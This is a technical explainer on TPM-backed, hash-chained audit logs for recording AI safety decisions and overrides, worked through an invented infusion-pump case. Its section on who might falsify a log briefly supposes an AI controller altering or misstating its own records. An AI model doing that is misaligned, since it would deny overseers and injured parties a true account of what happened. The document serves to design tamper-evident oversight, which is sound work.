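# Trusted platform module audit chains for logging AI safety decisions and overrides

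## What a hardware-backed decision log is for

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that holds cryptographic keys and a few special registers, which ordinary software can use only through fixed commands. An audit chain is a log in which each record carries a cryptographic trace of all the records before it. Together they let an outside party detect later changes to the log, even if whoever made them had full control of the computer. For an AI system, such a log can record safety decisions: what the system proposed, which rule or person stopped it, who overrode whom, and what the equipment then did.

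An invented case shows why anyone would want one. A hospital runs an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, under the control of an AI system. One night the log receives five records:

1. The AI controller proposes to raise the rate from 4 to 6 millilitres an hour.
2. A safety rule blocks the increase.
3. A physician overrides the block.
4. The pump raises the rate.
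5. A supervisor stops the system.

A week later the hospital, the manufacturer and the physician disagree about who decided. The hospital blames the manufacturer's controller, which proposed the higher rate. The manufacturer replies that its safety rule worked and that a physician overrode it. The physician says the pump was already running faster when the override prompt appeared on her screen, which would put record 4 before record 3. The dispute depends largely on whether the five records had this order and content that night. They are stored on a server that the hospital administers. Anyone with the administrator's password has had a week to swap two of them or write a new one, and the physician cannot rule that out with an ordinary log file.

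A sound log would not settle who was at fault. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The log can only give whoever judges the matter an agreed account of what the machines and people recorded, and when.

### The four building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) required that the function be easy for anyone to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. If someone changes the 6 in record 1 to a 5, the digest no longer matches, so a person who kept only the old digest can notice the change without having seen the patient's data.

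A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

In a hash chain, each record includes the digest of the one before, so a forger who changes one record must also rewrite every later one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses such a chain for its log. Each row stores a running number, the previous row's digest and its own, and a checking routine recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. A forger with enough privileges can also recompute every row and leave no break. The design can expose such a rewrite only if somebody has stored an earlier digest outside the system, as an anchor. The company Surety has run a commercial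 hash chain since 1995, and 2018 photographs in Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) show its then-current digest printed in the *New York Times*. If a forger rewrote the records behind that digest, the chain would no longer match the printed copies.

The TPM adds a different kind of protection, inside the machine. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes a chip that manufacturers had by then been putting on most business PCs for a decade. Its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a computer. The chip can hash and sign, and it has registers that no software can set directly. A program can only submit a digest, which the chip combines with the register's current value to compute the new one. The logger, the software that writes the records, sends the chip a digest of each record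 as it writes it. The chip can later sign the register's value so that an outsider can compare it with the log.

The log uses separate hardware because software cannot effectively verify itself. Osborn and Challener give the example of malicious code that runs with the same privileges as the antivirus program and switches it off. Such code could disable a logger in the same way. The chip is passive and responds only to commands. It has no connection to the drug line or the physician's screen, and it will accept the digest of any record, true or invented.

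### Detecting a change, and what detection leaves open

None of this prevents tampering. An administrator at the hospital can delete all five records tonight, and neither the chain nor the chip can stop this. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey and one of the founding papers on secure logs, states that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. That requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cryptography offers tamper evidence, meaning that a change will show, but only if the machine eventually communicates with someone trustworthy.

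Detecting tampering also does not recover the lost records. If entries are missing, whoever checks the log has to allow that the machine may have acted improperly and escaped audit, or that it acted properly and someone destroyed the record. In the pump case, proof of tampering would damage the hospital's position, but it would not show when the physician's override took place.

A supplier's claim that its log is "tamper-proof" therefore deserves distrust. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines six claims that companies commonly make about their agents, including that their logs are complete and tamper-proof. An auditor can check the signatures and compare the chain with a digest that another party holds, but according to Zhao, no such evidence can show that the log is tamper-proof.

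An unaltered log may also be incomplete. If the logger had never written record 2, the other four records would still form a valid chain, because, as Zhao observes, no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agent runs whose verification step caught all three kinds of tampering tested. Over ten test scenarios, however, the recorder captured on average only about 65 per cent of the evidence it should have gathered, because it did not yet cover some categories of event.

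Even a complete, unaltered log may be false. Record 3 names the physician, but a nurse may have been working in a session that the physician left open. Zhao constructs a similar case, in which an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in a chat window. The record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account, not what the user understood or intended.

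### Who might falsify the log

Schneier and Kelsey mainly had an intruder in mind. Suppose someone breaks into the hospital's server between record 4 and record 5. A good scheme can detect any change to the first four records, but it can't protect the fifth, because from then on the intruder controls what the machine writes.

The AI system could do the same if it gained administrator rights on the machine that holds the log. It may not even need those rights, since Zhao notes that agents often record their own approvals and that some of their actions are recorded only in the agent's own log. Before an intruder breaks in, the machine writes its records without interference, but a controller that writes its own records could misstate even the first one. Designers can reduce this danger by moving the logger out of the controller's reach, as *aiAuthZ* does by keeping all keys and policies off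 the machine that runs the agent.

The hardest case is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system and usually its logger too. In the pump case this is the hospital. The operator doesn't need to break in, because it already has the administrator's password. It chooses the logging software and what that software leaves out. It may also control the signing keys, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that in NovaFabric a custodian of the keys can sign a false record that no later check will catch. Above all, the operator has a motive to change the log after the event, when it knows which record it would like to be different. Schneier and Kelsey mention such an operator in passing, as the person in control of the machine who wants to "rewrite history".

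Haber and Stornetta started from much the same problem. A time-stamping service might conspire with a customer to back-date a document, so they included data from each customer's request in the next customer's certificate. A doubter could then contact the customers who came next and compare certificates. The only fraud left was to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A hospital that keeps its own log has no other customers whose records could be checked against its own. It holds the entire chain and can recompute five records in a fraction of a second.

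A TPM makes this harder because the hospital cannot set the register to the value that an edited log would require. The hospital could still restart the server, which clears the registers, and feed in the edited log from the beginning, but a signed register value that an outsider collected before the dispute would reveal the change. If an outsider held such a value, a dishonest hospital would have to falsify the record on the night itself, before anyone knew there would be a dispute or what it would be about. There is less opportunity to do this if an action cannot go ahead without its record. Haber and Stornetta imagined a telephone switch that could not process a call until it had linking data from the previous call. A pump could apply the same idea by raising the rate only after the digest of record 3 had reached the chip.

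If the hospital always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted outsider, it should send every record there immediately. Schneier and Kelsey say that the problem their scheme addresses then disappears. The scheme is for machines that are sometimes offline, and it lets the designer choose how often to report based on how often a takeover seems likely. A hospital also has a reason to withhold full records, because they contain patient data, whereas a digest discloses very little.

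### Where the technique comes from

Haber and Stornetta modelled their linked time-stamps for digital documents on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it difficult to remove or insert an entry without leaving signs. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee then defined forward integrity for audit logs, which requires that an attacker who seizes a machine and its current key still cannot forge entries from before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey built a full logging system on this principle, with a hash chain that they credit to Haber and Stornetta, and followed it with a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). After each entry, their machine hashes its secret key and overwrites the old one, so an intruder finds only the latest key and cannot recover earlier ones. The scheme depends on the machine destroying its old keys, and an operator who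 copied the first key could rewrite the whole log. Kelsey acknowledged the general point in a July 2006 message, reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that cryptographic logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Separately, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, responded to the malicious software of the late 1990s with the TPM, a chip that could keep a trustworthy record of how a computer had started. Osborn and Challener explain that each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece and adds the digest to a register before running it. This produces a chained log in hardware whose entries are programs, and a decision log replaces those entries with records of proposals, blocks and overrides.

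### The demand for auditable agents

Law and expert opinion now call for records of what AI systems do, but they are less specific about how to protect those records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao also points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the official documentation of eleven products for tracing AI agents in June 2026 and found that none offered cryptographic tamper evidence for stored traces, so an administrator could alter or delete a record without anyone knowing.

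The broadest statement of the need is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability the third of ten principles and states that an agent's decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties throughout ...". The report connects this with logging, tamper evidence and reconstructing events after an incident, and says the log should include plans the agent rejected as well as actions it took. By that standard, records 1 and 2 of the pump log matter as much as record 4, although neither changed the flow of the drug. The main report also calls AI behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge to safety testing in practice, which is a reason to take the second kind of falsifier seriously.

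The Consensus is a non-binding agreement among experts on what research and practice should aim for. Under it, developers should build the logging, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, should configure tamper evidence and protect the log. This division of labour doesn't resolve the hardest case, where the deployer is a party to the dispute, as the hospital is in the pump case.

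## What a record of a decision or override contains

Each of the five records in the pump log was only one line long, so they would leave much of the dispute open even if everyone agreed that nobody had altered them. Record 2 shows that a safety rule blocked the increase, but the hospital and the manufacturer may disagree about which rule and which version was running. Record 3 shows that a physician overrode the block, but does not include her name, her authority to do so or what her screen showed.

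Software makers have not settled on a format for such records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. Machine-learning tools log what a model produced, policy engines log which rules applied, and monitoring tools log the health of the servers, but Solozobov found no format that combined all of these with a record of human intervention. The paper also introduces Solozobov's own format, the Decision Event Schema, so the survey is not neutral. The gap still matters in a case like the pump, where the controller, the safety rule and the physician's screen may come from different suppliers.

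### Records 2 and 3 in full

The table writes out the block and the override with the fields that an investigator would need. All values are fictional.

| Field | Record 2: the block | Record 3: the override |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 2 | 3 |
| Time (UTC) | 11 March 2026, 02:14:07 | 11 March 2026, 02:15:42 |
| Proposed action | Pump 12: raise rate from 4 to 6 ml/h | The same action, with the same digest |
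| Inputs | Digests of the drug order, the patient's weight and the pump's status | Digest of the override screen, which showed a current rate of 4 ml/h |
| Model version | Controller 3.2 | Controller 3.2 |
| Policy version | Dose limits, version 14 | Override policy, version 6 |
| Rule that fired | No single increase above 25 per cent | Attending physicians may override the step limit |
| Outcome | Blocked | Allowed once, until 02:25:42 |
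| Authority holder | The dose-limit rules | Physician P-0417 |
| Source of authority | Hospital policy | Role of attending physician on this ward until 08:00 |
| Reason | An increase of 50 per cent exceeds the limit | "Pain not controlled; new rate is within the order" |
| Decision replaced | None | Record 2, with its digest |
| Previous record | Digest of record 1 | Digest of record 2 |

The sequence number gives each record a fixed place, so a deleted record leaves a gap. When *aiAuthZ* checks its log, it reports a gap separately from a broken link or a row that no longer matches its digest, which helps the verifier tell a deletion from an edit. The time is weaker evidence, because the operator sets the clock. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every action of an AI agent must pass before it takes effect. The checkpoint's log can use an event counter instead of the time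 of day.

The record has to specify the proposed action exactly, because an approval for 6 millilitres must not also cover 60. An AI agent may phrase one action in many ways, so Faramesh rewrites each proposal in a fixed form with seven parts: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could spread, and the context. In Fatmi's example, an English sentence and two differently worded commands to release a payments program all produce the same form and digest. The permit includes that digest, and the software that carries out actions rejects the permit for any other action. This check depends on the rewriting software keeping every detail that matters. In one of Fatmi's traces, it harmlessly drops a trailing space and an empty field from an email. If it dropped a unit of measurement, 6 millilitres and 6 milligrams would have the same digest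 and one approval would cover both.

Inputs are often too large or too confidential to copy into the log, so a record may hold only their digests, along with each input's source and version. Fatmi writes that replaying a decision requires nothing beyond the record itself, yet the record contains only a policy identifier and digests of the action and the system's state. The originals can't be recovered from digests, so an investigator would have to get them from an archive. If the hospital had deleted them, the chain would still pass verification, but nobody could rerun the decision. In record 3, the most important input is the physician's screen, because her account depends on what it showed.

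The model and policy versions identify the software and rules in force at that moment. Solozobov adds a digest of the active configuration, which would reveal a threshold changed without a new version being issued. None of these fields explains why a neural network produced its output. Solozobov accepts this limit, and for such systems the schema records the model's inputs, its output and the authority under which it operated. It also has a field for the model's confidence. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for messages between people and AI agents who share work, warns that a confidence score comes from the model itself and may not be comparable between models.

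A record should include both the rule and the outcome, because the manufacturer can't tell from "blocked" alone whether its own safety rule stopped the pump or something else did. *aiAuthZ* writes a short code for each decision, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, which identifies both the kind of rule and the file the agent tried to reach. Faramesh limits outcomes to permit, deny and defer. Deferring suspends the action until something changes, such as a person approving it.

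A name alone does not establish authority, since P-0417 may be a qualified physician who had no responsibility for this patient. Solozobov's schema therefore records a pseudonym, a role and a level of authorisation for this type of decision. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme for security teams at financial firms. Every task carries a list of the organisation, the user, the role, the permitted data and tools, the event that started the task, and the permission's start and end times. Later steps in the task can narrow these permissions but cannot widen them.

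The source of authority may be a role, a policy or a delegation. If the attending physician had asked a colleague to cover for her, record 3 should point to an earlier record of that delegation, including its limits and expiry. *aiAuthZ* ties authority to a particular human message by requiring each request from the agent to carry the identifier of the latest message whose signature the system has verified. An investigator will need these fields to establish who was in charge at 02:15.

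Software can fill in the reason for a rule's decision, but only the person can give the reason for an override. Shahid and colleagues pair this free text with short tags, so an organisation can count how often staff override the same rule for the same reason. The reason the physician writes may differ from why she acted. Solozobov's schema also has a field for the time between the system's output and the person's response. In this example it is 95 seconds. If it were one second, an investigator might doubt she had read the warning.

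The last two rows of the table both point to record 2 only because nothing else happened in between. On a server that handles forty pumps, the previous record could concern another patient. The link to the replaced decision includes that decision's digest as well as its number, so nobody can later attach the override to a different block.

### Why an override needs its own record

When the physician overrode the block, the logger could have reopened record 2 and changed "blocked" to "allowed". The edit would change the record's digest, and a verifier could not distinguish an honest update from a forgery. It would also delete the manufacturer's best evidence, that its rule had stopped the increase. Solozobov and Shahid et al. both rule out such edits. In the Decision Event Schema, the logger seals a record by computing its digest, and later information goes into a new record that refers to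 the old one. In CHAP, even a command to undo earlier work adds a correcting entry and leaves the history in place.

Solozobov's schema requires a separate, linked event only when one person overrides another. For the most common kind of override, in which a person overrides the system, one event can hold the system's original output, the person's replacement and the person's identity, and its main output field then shows the final result. A pump logger that used this single-event form would have to keep the record open until the physician acted. The chain would contain no trace of the block for 95 seconds, and if the server crashed in that time, the block might never reach the chain. A safety log should therefore seal the block immediately and record the override separately.

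The schema has a useful check on overrides. A record that a person overrode an automated decision fails validation unless it also contains the original output, the new output, the time, the person's identity and a reason.

An override may also change the proposal instead of allowing it. If the physician had allowed 5 millilitres instead of 6, record 3 would need to show both figures. CHAP records a precise list of edits to the agent's work and a digest of the version that the reviewer started from. It also has an optional flag for whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two call for different remedies, since frequent refinements point to poor delivery and frequent replacements to poor judgement.

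### Refusals, expired approvals and handovers

Many logs concentrate on what a system did, but a log of safety decisions also has to cover actions that did not go ahead. Without record 2, the override in record 3 would look like a routine approval.

Failed attempts matter too. Suppose a nurse tried to override the block at 02:15 and the software refused because her role did not allow it. Half a minute later, an override arrived from the physician's session. An investigator would want to see the nurse's attempt. *aiAuthZ* would log it, since it records every authentication result and every decision on a tool request. Fatouros and colleagues also log each denial, together with the condition that the request violated. CHAP would leave the attempt out of its evidence log, because the coordinator, the service that checks incoming messages, adds only those it accepts. Shahid and colleagues suggest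 keeping errors about rejected messages for debugging, but that is a separate and weaker record. An authorised reviewer's rejection of an agent's draft does enter the log, because the coordinator accepts the reviewer's message.

Approvals can also expire. In Faramesh, a permit may have a start and an end time, and if the equipment has not acted by the end time, the checkpoint must evaluate the action again. An operator can revoke an unused permit before it expires. In the table, the physician's approval ends at 02:25:42. If the pump had raised its rate at 02:30, a log that omitted the expiry would make the change look authorised.

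CHAP lets an agent ask a person a short question with a deadline and a default answer that takes effect if no reply comes. If the default takes effect, the record has to show that, or a later reader will think the person chose the answer. CHAP also lets people and agents declare that they should not decide a matter, so that a deliberate abstention doesn't look like a timeout.

A technical failure can also produce a refusal. When Faramesh cannot reach a decision, for example because the policy is missing, it denies the action. In Fatmi's test on a single workstation, all 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops ended in a denial or a deferral. Refusing after a failure is the safer default for most equipment, but the record should show whether a fault or a rule caused the refusal. Otherwise the manufacturer could attribute the refusal to a safety rule that never ran.

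Handovers also need to be recorded to show who held authority at each point. When a shift ends under CHAP, the outgoing person proposes a handover that lists the state of the work, the next step, any obstacles and the constraints in force. The coordinator reassigns the work only after the incoming person accepts. Recording both the proposal and the acceptance shows that the outgoing person remained responsible between the two. Transfers of control between a person and a machine need records too. After the supervisor's stop in record 5, for example, the log needs another record when someone allows the controller to resume.

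### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, and software can write the same record as bytes in many ways. Most of these designs use JSON, a common text format for structured data. In JSON, the lines `{"pump":12,"rate":6}` and `{"rate": 6.0, "pump": 12}` carry the same information but have different digests. If the logger hashed the first line and the hospital's database later returned the second, the verifier would report tampering although nobody had changed the information. After repeated false alarms, staff would learn to ignore the verifier, and a forger could dismiss a real alarm as another false one.

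Canonical encoding prevents this with fixed rules that always produce the same bytes for the same record. *aiAuthZ* sorts the field names and removes the spaces, but those two rules do not specify whether to write a number as 6 or 6.0. Solozobov uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, as do Shahid and colleagues. This internet specification, RFC 8785, also fixes how software writes numbers and special characters. It does not choose time zones or units, so the same moment written in London time and Paris time would still be different text. The format must therefore also prescribe one time zone and one unit for each quantity. Solozobov requires universal time.

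The rules must also state which parts of the record the digest covers, because a digest cannot include itself. Solozobov sets out an order for records that carry a signature:

1. The logger encodes the record without the signature value and the digest, and signs the result.
2. It inserts the signature value.
3. It encodes the record again, still without the digest, and hashes it.
4. It inserts the digest, which the next record will then repeat.

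A logger would send the digest from step 3 to the TPM. A verifier who left the signature out of that step would get a different digest and reject a valid record. Every record also includes the version number of the format, so that a verifier years later knows which rules to apply.

Canonical encoding ensures that one record always produces the same bytes. The rewriting step in Faramesh is also called "canonical", but it is meant to recognise when two differently worded proposals mean the same action. A mistake in that step can let an approval cover the wrong action, whereas an encoding mistake causes a false alarm.

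### What three published designs leave out

Faramesh has the shortest record: a sequence number, the policy version, the outcome, the time, and digests of the action, the system's state and the previous record. A hospital with the archived originals could use it to rerun old decisions under new rules, for example to find out how many of last year's increases a stricter limit would have stopped. But the record has no field for the rule that fired or for the reason.

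Faramesh also has no separate entry for an override. When a person approves an action, the approval becomes part of the system's state, and the checkpoint evaluates the action again. The pump log would contain a deferral followed by a permit with a different state digest. The physician's identity would be in the data used to compute that digest, which someone else has to keep. The safety rule would also have to defer the increase rather than deny it, because a denial is final.

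Above all, Faramesh records authorisation decisions and deliberately excludes their effects, so record 4 would not be in the log. Fatmi argues that an ordinary log of effects shows what happened but not why the system allowed it. That is a good reason to record decisions, but the pump case needs a record of effects as well, because the parties disagree about whether the pump sped up before or after the override. Fatmi's measurements are also a reason for caution about inferring effects from permits. In normal operation, 99.93 per cent of execution attempts did not bypass the permit check, and Fatmi attributes the remainder to faults and malformed requests that the test software deliberately introduced. A log of effects would show such exceptions on real equipment.

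CHAP has the most detailed override record of the three. Its sample record contains the reviewer, the digest of the original draft, each edit, the result, the reason, the tags, the relevant policies and the time. It does not contain the reviewer's role or the source of her authority, which CHAP keeps in a separate description of each participant. An investigator would need that description as it stood at the time of the override.

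Shahid and colleagues promise in their abstract that approvals are signed and that nobody can later disown them, but this depends on optional features. In its basic form, CHAP requires only an ordered log to which software adds entries, without signatures or links between digests. If an operator turns signing on, each participant signs with their own key, so the coordinator cannot forge a message from the physician. CHAP is still a draft. Two implementations pass the same tests, and Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to build a third.

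The Decision Event Schema covers the widest range of fields, including links to other systems and what should happen if one of them fails. It has fields for the role and authorisation level of the person who overrides, but not for who delegated the authority or when it expires. Only ten fields are mandatory in every record. The smallest permitted record leaves out the inputs, the policy version and the rule. It takes an estimated 200 to 500 bytes, compared with an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full record.

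For high-risk systems, Solozobov recommends the full record whenever a person overrides a decision. But the logger has to choose the size of record 2 before anyone knows whether record 3 will follow. An operator that wants to explain its overrides should therefore record every refusal in full.

Solozobov also concedes that people may fill in mandatory fields by habit. A physician who has to give a reason forty times a night may well type the same three words each time. A sensible format for the pump would combine CHAP's override record, the permission limits and expiry times from Fatouros and colleagues, and Solozobov's rule and version fields, and would add a record for each change in the drug's flow.

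### What EU law requires

Four articles of the EU's AI Act bear on these records, including Articles 12 and 14. Article 12 requires automatic logging of events. The log must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and it must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the monitoring of the system in use. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, including by overriding its output or stopping it, but it does not set out a format for recording an intervention.

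Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, such as the manufacturer of a hospital pump, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, such as the hospital. A patient might not discover an injury until two years later, so a hospital may need to keep its records for much longer than the minimum.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties to the dates in December 2027 and August 2028 that Zhao gives.

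None of the four articles requires tamper evidence, a hash chain, a TPM or any other particular hardware. Solozobov says the Act demands "tamper-resistant" logs and assigns a hash chain to Article 12, but the quoted wording of that article contains no such requirement. Fatouros and colleagues say that Article 14 requires a log that software can only add to, although that article is about human oversight. A hospital could meet Article 12 with a log that it is able to rewrite. An operator therefore has little reason to install a TPM unless it needs to convince other parties that its log is unaltered.

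### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right in some circumstances to have their personal data erased. If the hospital deleted record 3 at a patient's request, the chain would break, and a verifier could not tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Designers avoid this by storing the personal data outside the record and putting only its digest in the chain.

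*aiAuthZ* keeps messages, requests and results in encrypted columns of its database. The hash of each row covers the decision and digests of the content, but not the encrypted columns. To erase data, the software empties those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The row stays in place and the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* calls this "crypto-erasure", but it removes the data by emptying the columns rather than by destroying a key. Its gateway encrypts all the columns under one master key, so destroying that key would erase everybody's data at once.

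Emptying a column leaves the encrypted data in last month's backup, and the gateway still holds the key. To make erasure cover backups too, the logger encrypts each patient's data under a separate key and puts a digest of the encrypted data into the record. The hospital erases a patient's data by destroying that patient's key. Every copy then becomes unreadable, including those in backups, and the digest still matches the encrypted data. However, outsiders have to trust that the hospital did not keep a copy of the key, much as they must with the old keys in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

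A digest of readable data can reveal the data if there are few plausible values. Someone who holds the digest of an infusion rate, for example, could hash each plausible rate until one matched. Solozobov's advice to replace personal values with their digests has this weakness when the values are short or predictable. If the digest covers the encrypted data instead, a guesser would need the key. Alternatively, the logger can add a long random number to the data before hashing it and delete that number later.

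After the hospital destroys the key, the log still shows that physician P-0417 overrode a dose limit at 02:15:42, and it identifies the rule and the record she replaced. Anyone with the duty roster could work out who she was. If the pump's number is also readable, anyone with the bed list could identify the patient. The hospital could encrypt the proposed action and the reason as well, but erasing them would leave a record of an override without the dose it allowed. Shahid and colleagues leave the conflict between erasure and a permanent log to future versions of CHAP. Until designers agree on an answer, each operator has to decide, before writing the first record, which fields it may need to erase and which it may need to prove.

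## How the TPM fixes the content and order of records

The record digests go into a TPM register called a platform configuration register (PCR). A typical TPM has 24 PCRs, each as long as one digest. The procedure is simplest when no restart interrupts it, because a restart clears the register.

### Extending a register

For record number *i*, with H as the hash function, the steps are:

1. The logger computes the record's digest: `d_i = H(record i)`.
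2. It sends this digest to the chip in an extend command.
3. The chip joins the register's old value to the digest, hashes the joined string and keeps the result as the new value: `PCR_i = H(PCR_(i-1) || d_i)`.
4. The logger saves the full record on ordinary storage.

The double bar means that one string follows the other. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source start-up software for PCs, gives the same formula for the chip's original use, recording which programs a computer started.

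The chip has too little memory for the log itself, and a register is no longer after a million records than after one.

A verifier checks the log by replaying it. The verifier starts from the register's value before record 1, hashes each record, repeats the chip's calculation and compares the result with a register value that the chip has signed. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes this replay as part of checking a computer's start-up log. The verifier of a start-up log also compares its entries with the digests of known programs. A decision log can't be checked this way, because nobody has a reference digest for an override that happened once.

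The verifier must therefore compute every digest from the full text of the record. If it only replayed digests that the logger had stored beside the records, the hospital could rewrite the text of record 3, leave the old digest next to it, and pass. The same is true of the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the part of Linux that logs programs as they run. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, any format for sending that log must let the verifier recreate the original record and check its hash.

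### The pump log worked through

A SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal digits, which is too long to follow by eye, so the table below uses invented four-digit numbers instead. It also replaces the hash in step 3 with a simple rule, which offers no security but is easy to check with a calculator. The chip joins the old value and the digest into an eight-digit number, divides it by 9973, and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 0000. For record 2, the chip joins 4821 and 1093 to get 48,211,093, which leaves a remainder of 1611.

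In the edited log, somebody at the hospital has changed the physician in record 3 from P-0417 to P-0471.

| Record | Original digest | Register in the chip | Digest in the edited log | Replay of the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller proposes 6 ml/h | 4821 | 4821 | 4821 | 4821 |
| 2. Safety rule blocks | 1093 | 1611 | 1093 | 1611 |
| 3. Physician overrides | 7356 | 0988 | **5512** | **9117** |
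| 4. Pump raises the rate | 2640 | 9370 | 2640 | **9447** |
| 5. Supervisor stops the system | 9178 | 2870 | 9178 | **4949** |

The replay diverges at record 3. Records 4 and 5 have the same digests in both logs, but each calculation starts from the previous register value, so the difference carries through to the end. The chip holds 2870, but replaying the edited log gives 4949.

A verifier who has only the final value can tell that something changed, but not which record. The links between the records can help locate the change, because record 4 still contains 7356 as the digest of the record before it, and the edited record 3 no longer matches. A careful forger would correct the later links too, but the replay still would not end at 2870. If the verifier had also collected a signed register value after record 2, they could tell that the change came after that record, since both logs give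 1611 at that point.

The register fixes the order of the records as well. If the hospital swapped records 3 and 4 without changing their text, the replay would end at 3274.

This is the order in which the chip received the digests, which may differ from the order of events. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, warns that signed register values do not always reflect the order in which a system took measurements, especially if an attacker may control the software that submits them. The physician says the pump sped up before the override prompt appeared. A malicious logger could have submitted the override before the record of the higher rate, and the replay would confirm that false order.

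### Why a forged log will not match

To pass the replay, a forger needs a false log that produces the register's actual value. With four-digit digests, the forger could keep the false physician number in record 3 and reword the free-text reason until the record's digest came out as 7356 again, which would take about ten thousand attempts. Every register value would then match. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, or roughly 10^77, so a billion computers that each tried a billion versions a second would need more than 10^51 years to find a match.

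If the forged log's digests differ from the original's, the forger can't feasibly make the register values match again later. Suppose two different logs of equal length end in the same register value. In the last step, the chip hashed its old value joined to the last digest, and the replay of the forged log did the same with its own value and digest. If those inputs differ, the forger has found two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. If they are the same, the last digests match and so do the register values one step earlier, so the same argument applies to that step. Because the logs differ somewhere, working backwards must eventually lead to two different inputs with the same hash.

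If one log is shorter, working backward through both may reach its beginning first. The forger would then have needed an input whose digest equals the register's starting value, usually a string of zeros, which is also infeasible to find.

An operator that plans ahead has an easier task than someone who edits an existing record, because it can write both versions itself and use any two records with the same digest. For SHA-256, finding such a pair requires about 2^128 attempts, which would take the same billion computers some ten trillion years. Researchers have already produced such pairs for SHA-1, an older hash function that many TPMs still support.

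A TPM can keep several sets of registers, called banks, each with its own hash function. The verifier has to replay the log with the signed bank's hash function and should reject a SHA-1 bank. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires TPMs in PCs to support SHA-256 and the longer SHA-384.

### Quotes and attestation keys

The verifier also has to know what the register really holds. If the administrator could simply report a number, 4949 would do as well as 2870. The chip therefore offers a quote command, which works as follows:

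1. The software names the registers it wants and passes on a nonce, a fresh random value from the verifier. It has no way to supply the register values.
2. The chip reads the registers itself and hashes their values together.
3. It adds the nonce and details of its clock and firmware, and signs the whole statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the result of the replay in the same way as the chip, and compares the two digests.

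The chip signs with an attestation key, whose private half never leaves the chip. But TPM keys can also sign ordinary documents, so the administrator could write a file that looks exactly like a quote for 4949 and have the chip sign it.

A restriction on the attestation key prevents this. Every statement the chip composes begins with a fixed marker. The chip uses the restricted key to sign outside data only if it has hashed the data itself and confirmed that the marker is not at the start. The chip will therefore refuse to sign a forged quote that has the marker, and although it may sign one if the administrator leaves the marker out, the verifier will reject it.

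### Tying the key to a genuine chip

A valid signature proves little unless the verifier knows where the key is. The hospital could generate a key pair on a laptop, call it an attestation key and sign any register value.

The manufacturer's certificate closes this gap. A genuine TPM has an endorsement key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of it. The endorsement key normally serves only for decryption, so the chip cannot sign quotes with it. The verifier uses it to check the attestation key:

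1. The hospital's server sends the verifier the endorsement certificate and the public half of the attestation key.
2. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate.
3. The verifier encrypts a random secret for the endorsement key, together with a digest of the attestation key's public half and its restrictions.
4. The chip decrypts the secret and releases it only if it holds an attestation key with exactly that digest.
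5. The server returns the secret, and the verifier accepts the attestation key.

If the server submitted a key from a laptop, the chip would not release the secret in step 4. The server also could not present an unrestricted key as a restricted one, because the digest covers the restrictions. The procedure relies on the certificate, and the Trusted Computing Group's *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* excludes devices without a trusted endorsement key from its protocols.

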